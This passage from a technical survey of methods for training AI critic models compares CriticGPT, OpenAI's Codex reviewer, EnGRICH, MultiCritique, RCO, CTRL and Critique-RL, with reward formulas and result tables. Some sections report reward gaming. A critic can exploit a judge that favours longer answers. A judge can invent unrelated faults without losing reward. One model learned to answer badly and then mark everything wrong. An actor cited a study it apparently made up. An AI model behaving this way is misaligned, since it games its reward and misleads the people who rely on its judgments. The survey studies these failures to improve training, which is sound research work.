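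The faults inserted for CriticGPT were also more severe and harder for people to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert bugs instead, since these might look more like a model's own mistakes. *Tricky²* (2026) does this with GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model, because natural model errors are hard to collect in large numbers. However, a model told to add a bug may still make different mistakes from one trying to write good code.

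To measure false alarms, researchers also need some work without inserted faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put 357 errors into copies of 30 scientific papers and kept an unaltered copy of each. An unaltered copy may still contain faults. Dong read the objections to supposedly clean results and datasets and found that some of the objections were right.

### Code review at OpenAI since CriticGPT

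OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, its 2025 programming model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) cite CriticGPT as an influence in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, but say it wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, which helps it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5, the general model it is based on.

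Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments with a high expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right. If the bug is minor and catching it saves only 15 minutes, the threshold is about 86 percent. False alarms matter less during a model's training, so Trębacz and colleagues use more sensitive checks for it.

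They can also see whether authors act on a comment. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, or 46 percent when Codex had written the change entirely by itself. This is closer to a revision test than a preference is, though an author can follow bad advice. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted this evidence because even the experienced engineers it hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. If experts need an hour to judge one comment, quick preferences between critiques are a weak basis for training.

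In 2026, Long Yue of the news site Wallstreetcn reported that Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, considers OpenAI's review models superhuman. An automatic security check now covers every proposed change at the company and blocks any it flags, whereas with CriticGPT a person decided what to do about each comment.

### EnGRICH: learning from people's written critiques

CriticGPT's reward model learns from contractors' rankings which critique is better, but not why. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of people's written reasons. It trains a judge model that reads two responses, writes a critique comparing them and picks the better one. A judge rewarded only for its pick can choose correctly for bad reasons, as with LLaVA-Critic-R1 and ToolRM.

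Their training data has 60,000 pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. Only 12,000 pairs also come with a critique by a person. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns these critiques into lists of key points, and a smaller model learns to write similar lists by reading only the task and the two responses. Another model then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's quality is

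$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

With four key points, a critique that gets three right and omits one scores $6/7$, or 0.86. If it misstates the fourth instead, it scores $6/8$, or 0.75. The judge's full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid but the pick is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if both are right} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on quality. A good critique therefore can't make up for a wrong pick. If all eight attempts at a pair pick the wrong response, the judge gets another try at one of them, with the key points and their labels but not the right answer. A successful retry replaces the failed attempt, so GRPO has something to learn from.

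The model that writes the key points also keeps learning during this training. The method extends to the other 48,000 pairs, which have no human critique, by rewarding this model more when its points give higher scores to critiques that led to the right pick.

Li, Wang and colleagues report average scores across seven tests of judging:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
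| Reward for format and the right pick | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF, an earlier method that rewards similarity to people's critiques | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

When they scored critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.36, about the same as with no reward for critiques. The gain in accuracy seems to depend on extending the key points to the other pairs. The quality reward also made the reasons better. Without it, 25.8 percent of Gemma's correct picks came with an unreliable critique, compared with 17.1 percent for the full method. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

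Some of the supervision comes from Qwen3.7-Max rather than people. It extracts the key points and labels examples for the model that checks them. The formula ignores claims that don't concern a key point, so a judge could invent an unrelated fault without losing reward. CriticGPT's raters were asked a separate question about invented faults.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the critiques improve revisions, which McAleese and colleagues did not. They gave critiques by the trained Qwen3-4B judge to two larger models, which used them to revise answers to math problems, programming tasks and open-ended requests. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than critiques by judges trained with the competing methods. The judge's reward did not depend on the revisions, so training never directly favored a critique for being useful to an actor.

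## MultiCritique and RCO: scoring a critique by many revisions

To reward critiques for being useful, developers have to see how an actor revises its draft in response. A single revision is weak evidence because the actor's writing is partly random, so the same critique can lead to a better revision on one attempt and a worse one on the next. Anagent's filter relies on one revision per critique. MultiCritique and RCO, two other systems for training critics, have actors revise the same draft many times.

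### Why one revision isn't enough

Suppose half of all critiques are useful. A useful critique leads to an improvement 70 percent of the time. A useless one does so 50 percent of the time, because actors sometimes fix a problem without help. If developers keep every critique whose single revision improved on the draft, the useful share of what they keep is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.58.$$

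That is only a little better than keeping everything. Now suppose the actor revises eight times with each critique, and developers keep the critiques that lead to at least six improvements. If $p$ is the chance that one revision improves the draft, the chance that a critique passes is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{8-k}.$$

This is 55.2 percent for a useful critique and 14.5 percent for a useless one, so about 79 percent of the critiques that pass are useful. For 100 useful and 100 useless critiques, the results look like this:

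| Improvements required | Revisions written | Useful critiques kept | Useless critiques kept | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 200 | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| At least 6 of 8 | 1,600 | 55 | 14 | 79% |
| At least 20 of 32 | 6,400 | 87 | 11 | 89% |

If developers keep a critique only when at least six of its eight revisions are improvements, they discard about 130 of the 200 critiques, including 45 useful ones. They also need about 29 revisions to find each useful critique, compared with three when the actor revises once. With 32 revisions per critique, they lose far fewer useful critiques but need about 74 revisions for each one they keep.

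The calculation treats the revisions as independent. In practice, one model's revisions of one draft tend to succeed or fail together, so eight of them provide less evidence than eight independent tests. Repetition can help rule out luck, but it can't show that the critique caused the gain. The actor might have improved the draft 70 percent of the time with any critique, or with none.

### How MultiCritique builds its data

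Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe MultiCritique in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*. They chose its critics from the strongest available in April 2024.

1. Eleven models answer 10,700 requests covering 123 kinds of task. Lan and colleagues keep answers of varying quality, about three per request, as drafts.
2. Four models critique each draft: GPT-4, an early Claude model, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each critique is a list of separate points that locate a flaw, describe it and suggest a fix.
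3. GPT-4 reads all four critiques and sorts every point into one of seven quality categories. Each category has a severity score, and a higher total means a worse critique.
4. GPT-4 merges the accurate points into one critique and corrects or drops the others. The merged critiques are the examples for SFT.
5. For preference training, Lan and colleagues pair critiques of the same draft whose totals are far enough apart, using a threshold of five points. The critique with the lower total becomes the preferred one.
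6. Four smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, revise the draft eight times using each critique. This gives 32 revisions per critique.
7. A reward model scores the revisions. For mathematics, a program checks the final answers instead. A pair survives only if the preferred critique's revisions have the higher average.

The surviving 19,700 pairs alone required about 1.26 million revisions. Open models wrote these, which added computing time but no fees to OpenAI or Anthropic. Fees to those two companies came to about $9,300 for the whole dataset, or 29 cents per draft. Lan and colleagues estimate that one human-written critique costs $8.

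The filter in the last step compares two critiques, unlike the calculation above, which compares revisions with the draft, but averaging helps for the same reason. Suppose the better critique raises the expected score of a revision by a quarter of the standard deviation between revisions. With one revision per critique, the better critique's revision scores higher about 57 percent of the time. With 32 independent revisions per critique, the better critique's average is higher about 84 percent of the time.

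As on one reading of Anagent's filter, a pair can survive even if both critiques made the draft worse.

After SFT, Lan and colleagues use these pairs to train the critic with the two-stage method that OpenAI used for CriticGPT.

### Why not copy one strong model?

Many developers train critics on critiques by GPT-4 alone. Lan and colleagues object that critiquing is so difficult that even a strong model makes mistakes, and that a critic trained on those mistakes will repeat them and may make them worse. If four models critique the same draft, one may find a fault the others missed, and comparing their critiques can expose a false claim.

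They tested this by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on the merged critiques and on each model's critiques separately. GPT-4 graded the resulting critics' feedback from 1 to 10. The critic trained on merged critiques got 5.17, and the one trained on GPT-4's own critiques got 5.07. The difference was clearer when five other models used the feedback to revise mathematics and code. With the merged data, 20.9 percent of the revisions were correct, compared with 18.4 percent with GPT-4's.

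Merging therefore seems to help, but GPT-4 still decides which points are accurate and writes the final critique. Some of the gain may come from giving GPT-4 a second look at the draft. Having GPT-4 merge four of its own critiques would show how much the other models contribute.

GPT-4's decisions about individual points are also disputable. When Lan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B repeat the task, the two models agreed with GPT-4 on whether a point was correct 71 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Lan and colleagues check GPT-4's preferences against revisions because they consider judging a critique harder than critiquing a response.

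### Results with and without the filter

The comparison below starts from one SFT-trained critic and adds preference training with or without the revision filter. The second column shows how closely the critic's ratings of responses follow human ratings. GPT-4 graded the critiques and the general revisions from 1 to 10.

| Training | Agreement with human ratings | Quality of critiques | Correct revisions, mathematics and code | Quality of revisions |
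|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.15 | 5.71 | 19.33% | 5.78 |
| Preference training, unfiltered pairs | 63.05 | 4.84 | 18.79% | 5.99 |
| Preference training, filtered pairs | 63.28 | 6.07 | 19.26% | 6.33 |

The filter mainly affected the critic's written feedback and made almost no difference to how well the critic rated responses. Training on unfiltered pairs lowered critique quality by 0.87 points, while training on filtered pairs raised it by 0.36. A revision filter can thus improve a critic even though it removes training data.

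The evidence is weaker for correctness. Preference training didn't increase the share of correct revisions in mathematics and code, with or without the filter. Lan and colleagues attribute this to instability in the benchmark's evaluation of those revisions. The filter may also be less reliable for code, because they found that reward models judge both mathematics and code poorly, and they describe an exact check only for mathematics.

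GPT-4 rated the critiques lower after unfiltered training but rated the revisions made with them slightly higher, so critique quality and revision quality can evidently move in opposite directions.

The experiment compares a filter that uses 32 revisions per critique with using no filter, so it doesn't show how a filter with one revision would have done. Lan and colleagues also found only limited gains in early tests on a 72-billion-parameter model. That model was already a better critic than GPT-4 on their benchmarks, and a critic has less to learn from models that are no better than it is.

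### RCO: the share of revisions that improve

MultiCritique uses revisions to decide which preference pairs to keep. In Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), Yu and colleagues use the revisions as the reward itself. They call this reward critique utility, the probability that a judge prefers a revision made with the critique to the original draft:

$$u(c) = P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid c)$$

To estimate it, the actor writes $M$ revisions using critique $c$, and a judge model compares each revision with the draft twice, reversing the order the second time. In each comparison, the revision gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The estimate $\hat u(c)$ is the average of these $2M$ scores.

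Suppose an actor uses one critique to write five revisions of a draft. Each revision is compared with the draft in both orders and earns one point per win. Three revisions win both comparisons, for six points. One wins in only one order, for one point, and the fifth loses both times. The critique's utility is $7/10 = 0.7$.

Yu and colleagues derive a training objective from this number. The derivation starts like that of DPO. (The formulas leave out the task $x$ and draft $y_0$, which stay fixed.)

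The critic $\pi$ should write useful critiques without drifting far from its frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi}[u(c)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term measures that drift. As in DPO, the best possible critic is

$$\pi^*(c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\, e^{u(c)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{u(c)/\beta}\right],$$

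where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)$ and taking logarithms gives the amount by which each critique's log probability should change:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} = \frac{u(c)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

DPO cancels $Z$ by comparing two critiques. RCO has a numerical utility for each critique, so it can estimate $Z$ directly. The starting critic writes $N$ critiques of the same draft, and

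$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\hat u(c_i)/\beta}.$$

Every critique now has a numerical target, and training minimizes the squared distance from it:

$$L_{\text{RCO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi(c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i)} - \left[\frac{\hat u(c_i)}{\beta} - \log \hat Z\right]\right)^2\right]$$

### Four critiques of one draft

Yu and colleagues use four critiques per draft, five revisions per critique and $\beta = 0.1$. Here is how the objective would treat four invented critiques of the draft about Systems A and B, which gave 68.2 where the table had 58.2:

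| Critique | Utility | $\hat u/\beta$ | Target change in log probability | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the figure and the comparison | 0.9 | 9 | +1.24 | 3.5 |
| B: says to check the long-document figures | 0.7 | 7 | −0.76 | 0.47 |
| C: asks for more detail | 0.5 | 5 | −2.76 | 0.063 |
| D: wrongly "corrects" a short-document figure | 0.1 | 1 | −6.76 | 0.0012 |

The estimate of $Z$ is the average of $e^9$, $e^7$, $e^5$ and $e^1$, or about 2,338, and its logarithm is 7.76. Subtracting 7.76 from the third column gives the fourth.

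Critique B becomes less likely, even though it usually led to a better revision, because critique A was more useful. If all four critiques had a utility of 0.9, every target would be zero, so the critic would learn nothing from a draft that improves no matter which critique it gets. DPO's pairs wouldn't capture that B's utility is much closer to A's than D's is.

The objective weights bad critiques heavily. At the start of training, D alone accounts for 82 percent of this draft's loss.

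It is also sensitive to noise. With $\beta$ at 0.1, changing one of the ten verdicts from a loss to a win raises $\hat u/\beta$ by 1, which multiplies the critique's target probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. If a critique's true utility is 0.7, an estimate from five revisions is typically off by about 0.2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five revisions and four critiques may be too few.

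But when they reduced these numbers to one revision and two critiques, results became only slightly worse. A single revision was a poor test in the calculation for filters, but it probably works better here because training averages over thousands of drafts. Even if a lucky revision gives one critique too high a reward, useful critiques still get higher rewards on average, so the critic can learn as much from many noisy rewards as from fewer precise ones. Repeated revisions probably matter more when developers need to judge each critique accurately, as they do when choosing examples for SFT.

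### RCO against other critics

Yu and colleagues trained five critics, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on conversation, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Each critic's training data required 160,000 revisions of 8,000 drafts, and Qwen2.5-72B judged each revision twice.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics with DPO on preferences between critiques. The same judge picked the better of two critiques of a draft without seeing any revisions. They gave this method five times as many drafts so that both methods used the same number of verdicts.

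In the tests, the actor wrote one revision per critique, and GPT-4 compared it with the draft. These are the average utilities, multiplied by 100, with Llama-3-8B as the critic. The second column is for actors revising without a critic, and the last is for an untrained critic almost nine times as large.

| Task | No critic | Untrained | Trained on critique preferences | RCO | Untrained Llama-3-70B |
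|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| Summarization | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 | 86.3 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Code | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Overall | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 82.2 |

Without a critic, the actors scored a utility of 72.6, which is a fairer baseline than 50, the score at which revisions are no better than drafts. The critic trained on critique preferences barely improved on that baseline, while RCO added about 12 points.

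RCO also gave each of the other four critics its highest overall utility, between 78.8 and 81.9. The critics trained on critique preferences scored between 72.3 and 74.2. Only the Llama-3-8B critic scored higher than the untrained Llama-3-70B.

Llama-3-70B, the strongest actor, gained the least from RCO's critics, but they were the only critics that helped it. It scored 87.5 when it revised alone. Critiques from the five much smaller critics trained on critique preferences lowered its score to between 80.4 and 84.8, while critiques from RCO's critics raised it to between 89.1 and 93.6.

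RCO also does better on tests with known answers. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actors first got 17.1 percent right. They reached 21.9 percent with the Llama-3-8B critic trained on critique preferences, 25.4 percent with the untrained one and 32.3 percent with RCO's. The untrained 70-billion-parameter critic still did better, at 36.9 percent. On a set of short programming tasks, the actors scored only slightly higher with RCO's critic (41.1 percent) than with the untrained critic (39.3 percent).

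These results don't isolate the benefit of judging revisions, because RCO also uses a different training objective. Yu and colleagues could separate the two effects by ranking critiques by utility and training on the resulting pairs with DPO. If this worked as well as RCO, the gain would come from judging revisions rather than from the squared-error objective.

RCO's critics also became better at choosing between two responses, which they weren't trained to do. On RewardBench, a standard test of this skill, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 77.6 percent. Transfer seems to work in the other direction too, since training ToolRM to choose slightly improved its written feedback.

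### Critiques that people liked better

Yu and colleagues then had three doctoral students in computing compare both the critiques and the revisions for 200 drafts, 40 from each task. The critic was Llama-3-8B, and Llama-2-7B wrote the revisions. Each comparison was between RCO's critic and one of the others, and the remaining percentages are ties.

| RCO compared with | RCO's critique preferred | Other critique preferred | RCO's revision preferred | Other revision preferred |
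|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 48.0% | 17.0% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B | 66.0% | 15.5% | 43.0% | 23.5% |
| Critic trained on critique preferences | 38.0% | 29.5% | 47.5% | 27.0% |

When people judged the critiques, the critic trained on critique preferences came closest to RCO, losing by 8.5 points. The untrained critic lost by 31 points and the 70-billion-parameter one by 50.5. But in the revisions, all three lost to RCO by about 20 points.

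Nobody compared those three critics directly, so their ranking depends on how each did against RCO. Each margin is uncertain by about 11 points either way, which is too little to explain the large differences between the critiques but enough to hide a modest difference between the revisions.

The students agreed about revisions in 74 to 80 percent of cases, but about critiques in only 59 to 63 percent. CriticGPT's contractors also found it hard to agree on which critique was better overall. Preferences between critiques are therefore a noisier and less relevant signal than preferences between revisions.

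The students' reasons help explain the mismatch. They often chose the preference-trained critic's critiques for their thoroughness, while their reasons for choosing RCO's were more often accuracy or constructive suggestions. A reader may appreciate a long analysis of what is wrong, but the actor needs guidance on what to write instead.

In one example, a user wants a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dessert, and the draft is a long list of vegetables. The preference-trained critic correctly identifies that this isn't a recipe, but describes koldskål as a soup with pickled vegetables. The actor then writes a recipe with pickled cabbage and carrots. RCO's critic describes koldskål as a cold sour milk dish, and the actor writes a recipe for a dessert with sugar, vanilla and fruit.

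Another user asks what a steel rocking chair is made of. The preference-trained critic recommends adding evidence, such as citations to academic studies, and the actor cites a study in the *Journal of Materials Science* that it seems to have made up. The actor had no way to look up evidence, though asking for it often sounds like good advice.

Using a stronger actor doesn't remove the problem, though a more capable one might have ignored that suggestion. Llama-3-70B wrote worse revisions with advice from the preference-trained critics than it did on its own.

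When a critic's feedback goes to an actor, a critique that reads well is a poor substitute for one that improves the actor's output. Developers who have people or a judge model choose between critiques should at least check some of those choices by comparing the revisions that the critiques lead to. How a critique reads matters more when a person will use it, as with CriticGPT, although even then a thorough critique can be wrong.

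### What depends on the judge

RCO doesn't judge critiques directly, but it still needs a judge to compare revisions with drafts. The reward therefore reflects the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers longer answers, a critic can get a higher reward by telling the actor to add detail.

Yu and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B critic with six different judges. The table gives each judge's accuracy on RewardBench and the utility the critic achieved, as measured by GPT-4:

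| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy | Critic's utility |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| The untrained critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 |

Only PairRM, which was little better than chance, led to a much weaker critic. The untrained critic worked almost as well as far more accurate judges, so RCO may not need a stronger model. Comparing a revision with its draft may be easier than RewardBench's comparisons, and averaging ten verdicts reduces the effect of random mistakes.

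Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects every verdict, though, and this experiment could fail to detect one. If GPT-4 and the training judges both favor longer answers, for example, the critic's utility would rise in training and in the test. The students also preferred RCO's revisions, which provides a partial check.

The mathematics results suggest that the judge rewards more than correct answers. Across MATH and a set of grade-school problems, RCO's Llama-3-8B critic raised the actors' average accuracy by about 22 points. A judge that looked only at final answers, and called a tie when both were right or both were wrong, would give a utility of about $50 + 22/2 = 61$. GPT-4's judgments gave 76.2, although they covered only a sample of these problems. GPT-4 had a reference answer and instructions to consider helpfulness as well as correctness. Many of the revisions it preferred must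 have been better explained, or more convincingly wrong, without having a better final answer.

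## CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic: rewarding critiques that lead to correct answers

A program can check answers to mathematics and programming tasks, so no judge model is needed. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore reward a critic when the actor's revision is correct. RCO defines a critique's utility as the chance that a judge prefers the revision, and in these systems it becomes the chance that the revision is correct. A critic is no longer rewarded for making a wrong answer sound better, but it can still earn rewards without learning to recognize mistakes, or by giving the actor the answer.

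### CTRL: rewards from unit tests

Xie and colleagues built CTRL to critique programs. The critic and the actor both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the actor stays fixed during training. Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

Few critiques by an untrained critic lead to a working program, so training starts with SFT on critiques that the model writes with help:

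1. The actor writes a program, and a computer runs it on the unit tests.
2. The results become a hint. If the program fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start. If it fails only some, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output.
3. The model writes a critique using the hint, with instructions not to mention it. Xie and colleagues discard critiques that do.
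4. The critic learns to write these critiques from the problem and the program alone.

The critic therefore has to work out from the code what the tests would have revealed. The next stage trains the critic with GRPO, using eight critiques of each program and one revision per critique. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization, but the network that estimates future reward gave unstable predictions of critique quality.

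The table gives results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Figures are percentages of all programs, averaged over five runs.

| Feedback | Passed | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | | |
| Test results without a critique | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
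| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL after SFT | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after SFT and GRPO | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After SFT, the critic repaired more programs than before but also broke more. Its advice broke about 38 percent of previously correct programs. GRPO cut this to 11 percent, and the critic then did as well without the test results as the untrained critic did with them.

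GRPO barely improved the critic's verdicts, though. SFT raised the critic's F1 score, which here gives equal weight to correct and incorrect programs, from 61.2 to 68.6, and GRPO raised it only to 69.1.

Over five rounds of revision, the pass rate on CodeContests rose to 16.2 percent with CTRL's critiques, compared with 12.5 percent with GPT-4o's. Across three benchmarks, five rounds with the untrained Qwen critic left the average pass rate slightly lower than no revision.

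CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a much stronger programmer than the model the critic was trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved 20.6 percent of the problems alone, 21.0 percent after critiquing itself and 23.0 percent with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o did worse with CTRL (33.4 percent) than with the untrained Qwen critic (35.4 percent) or its own critiques (34.8 percent). Averaged over the three benchmarks, CTRL's lead over GPT-4o's self-critique was about a third of a point after one round and 1.7 points after five.

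### What an outcome reward leaves out

Xi and colleagues argue that rewarding revisions alone makes a critic more helpful without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tried three outcome rewards with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math problems:

| Draft | Revision | Correct revision | Change in correctness | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
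| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL rewards a critique when it leads to a correct revision. For critiques of the same draft, this reward differs from the change in correctness by a constant, so both rank the critiques in the same order.

Both rewards made the critic too conservative, so it protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones. With the correction reward, the critic fixed more wrong answers but put right ones at greater risk. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues report that training could even collapse.

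A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic thinks a draft is right with probability $q$. If it approves, the actor keeps its answer. If it objects, the actor repairs a wrong draft with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Let $G_w$ be the reward gained by a repair and $G_r$ the reward lost when a right answer is spoiled. Objecting pays when

$$(1-q)\, f\, G_w > q\, s\, G_r.$$

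Suppose objections repair 25 percent of wrong drafts and spoil 40 percent of right ones. With the first two rewards, $G_w$ and $G_r$ are both 1, so the critic should approve any draft with more than a 38 percent chance of being right, including many that it thinks are probably wrong. The correction reward lowers $G_r$ to 0.2 and raises the threshold to 76 percent, so the critic should object to many drafts that it thinks are probably right.

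Because this actor's repairs are so unreliable, approving a doubtful draft can be the critic's best choice. But the verdict then depends on a prediction of what the actor will do, so it would mislead a person or a better actor who took it as a judgment of the draft. A critic that approves most drafts also gets little training in writing useful objections.

### An actor that is usually wrong

The problem is worse when the actor rarely succeeds. Suppose one actor gets 10 of 100 answers right and another gets 70 right, and both respond to objections as above. The careful critic in this table judges 80 percent of right drafts and 80 percent of wrong drafts correctly:

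| Critic | Correct verdicts, weak actor | Right answers after revision, weak actor | Correct verdicts, strong actor | Right answers after revision, strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 10 | 10.0 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Always says "wrong" | 90 | 28.5 | 30 | 49.5 |
| Careful | 80 | 27.2 | 80 | 70.4 |

With the weak actor, the critic that always says "wrong" beats the careful one on both measures, so neither an outcome reward nor a reward for correct verdicts would discourage it. It even helps, since a weak actor gains a lot from trying again. But it can't recognize a mistake, and it would cause the strong actor to replace more than a quarter of its right answers with wrong ones.

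Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, where they trained a single model to solve math problems and to critique solutions. They call sampling several answers to a question a first-order rollout, and sampling several critiques of one answer a second-order rollout. About 10 percent of the answers by their model, Qwen2.5-7B, were right early in training and 45 percent later. Most answers were therefore wrong throughout training, so a plain reward for correct verdicts favored calling answers wrong.

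Their best remedy was to keep one right and one wrong answer to each question, which raised the accuracy of verdicts on a balanced test from 74.9 to 78.6 percent. Giving rarer verdicts a larger reward raised it to 77.4 percent. For example, if 10 percent of answers were right, correctly approving a right answer would earn 3.5 and correctly rejecting a wrong one would earn 0.39. A critic that always said "right" and one that always said "wrong" would then both average 0.35, while the careful critic would average 0.56.

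Balancing the data doesn't help if the model also generates the answers it critiques. Yang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its critiques while it kept generating new answers to critique, and it learned to answer badly and mark everything wrong. CTRL and Critique-RL avoid this by keeping the actor fixed.

### Critique-RL's two stages

Xi and colleagues' remedy is to teach the critic to judge answers before teaching it to help. After SFT, the first stage rewards only the verdict. The reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the critic's verdict on the draft is correct and 0 otherwise, and a penalty limits drift from the SFT critic:

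$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{dis}}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second stage adds a reward of 1 for a correct revision, $r_{\text{refine}}$. In the version that Xi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, the penalty now limits drift from the critic that finished the first stage, $\pi_{\text{I}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}\right] - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{I}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

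$\beta_1$ determines how much reward a correct verdict earns when the revision fails. Xi and colleagues give it as 0.2 in their main text and 0.9 in an appendix. At 0.2, a correct revision counts five times as much as a correct verdict, while at 0.9 the two count almost equally.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. All figures are percentages, and "verdicts" is how often the critic correctly judged whether the draft was right.

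| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | | 50.0 | |
| SFT only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Outcome reward, CTRL's method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, with no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
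| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

Training with only the second stage, which also rewards verdicts, scores just 1.0 point below the full method on MATH and 2.8 below on AQuA. Much of the improvement over CTRL's method therefore seems to come from rewarding verdicts at all, and less from rewarding them first. On AQuA, when the second stage ran without the verdict reward and the drift penalty, the critic's verdicts fell back to being no better than they were after SFT.

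Training the critic also worked better than training the actor directly. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, ordinary reinforcement learning brought the actor to 49.8 percent accuracy, and taking the most common of 12 answers raised that to 56.8. A single round of drafting, critique and revision with Critique-RL reached 58.4.

The verdicts were less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues paired the critics with a reasoning model on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance. The actor got 21.6 percent of the questions right on its own. Critics trained with SFT or outcome rewards judged only 21 to 24 percent of its answers correctly, about the same as approving every answer would have scored. Critique-RL's critic judged 51.1 percent correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 78 percent.

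The actor's accuracy still rose to about 29 or 30 percent with every critic. If most critics were approving nearly everything, much of that gain must have come from the second attempt itself. Critique-RL's more accurate verdicts added only about one point.

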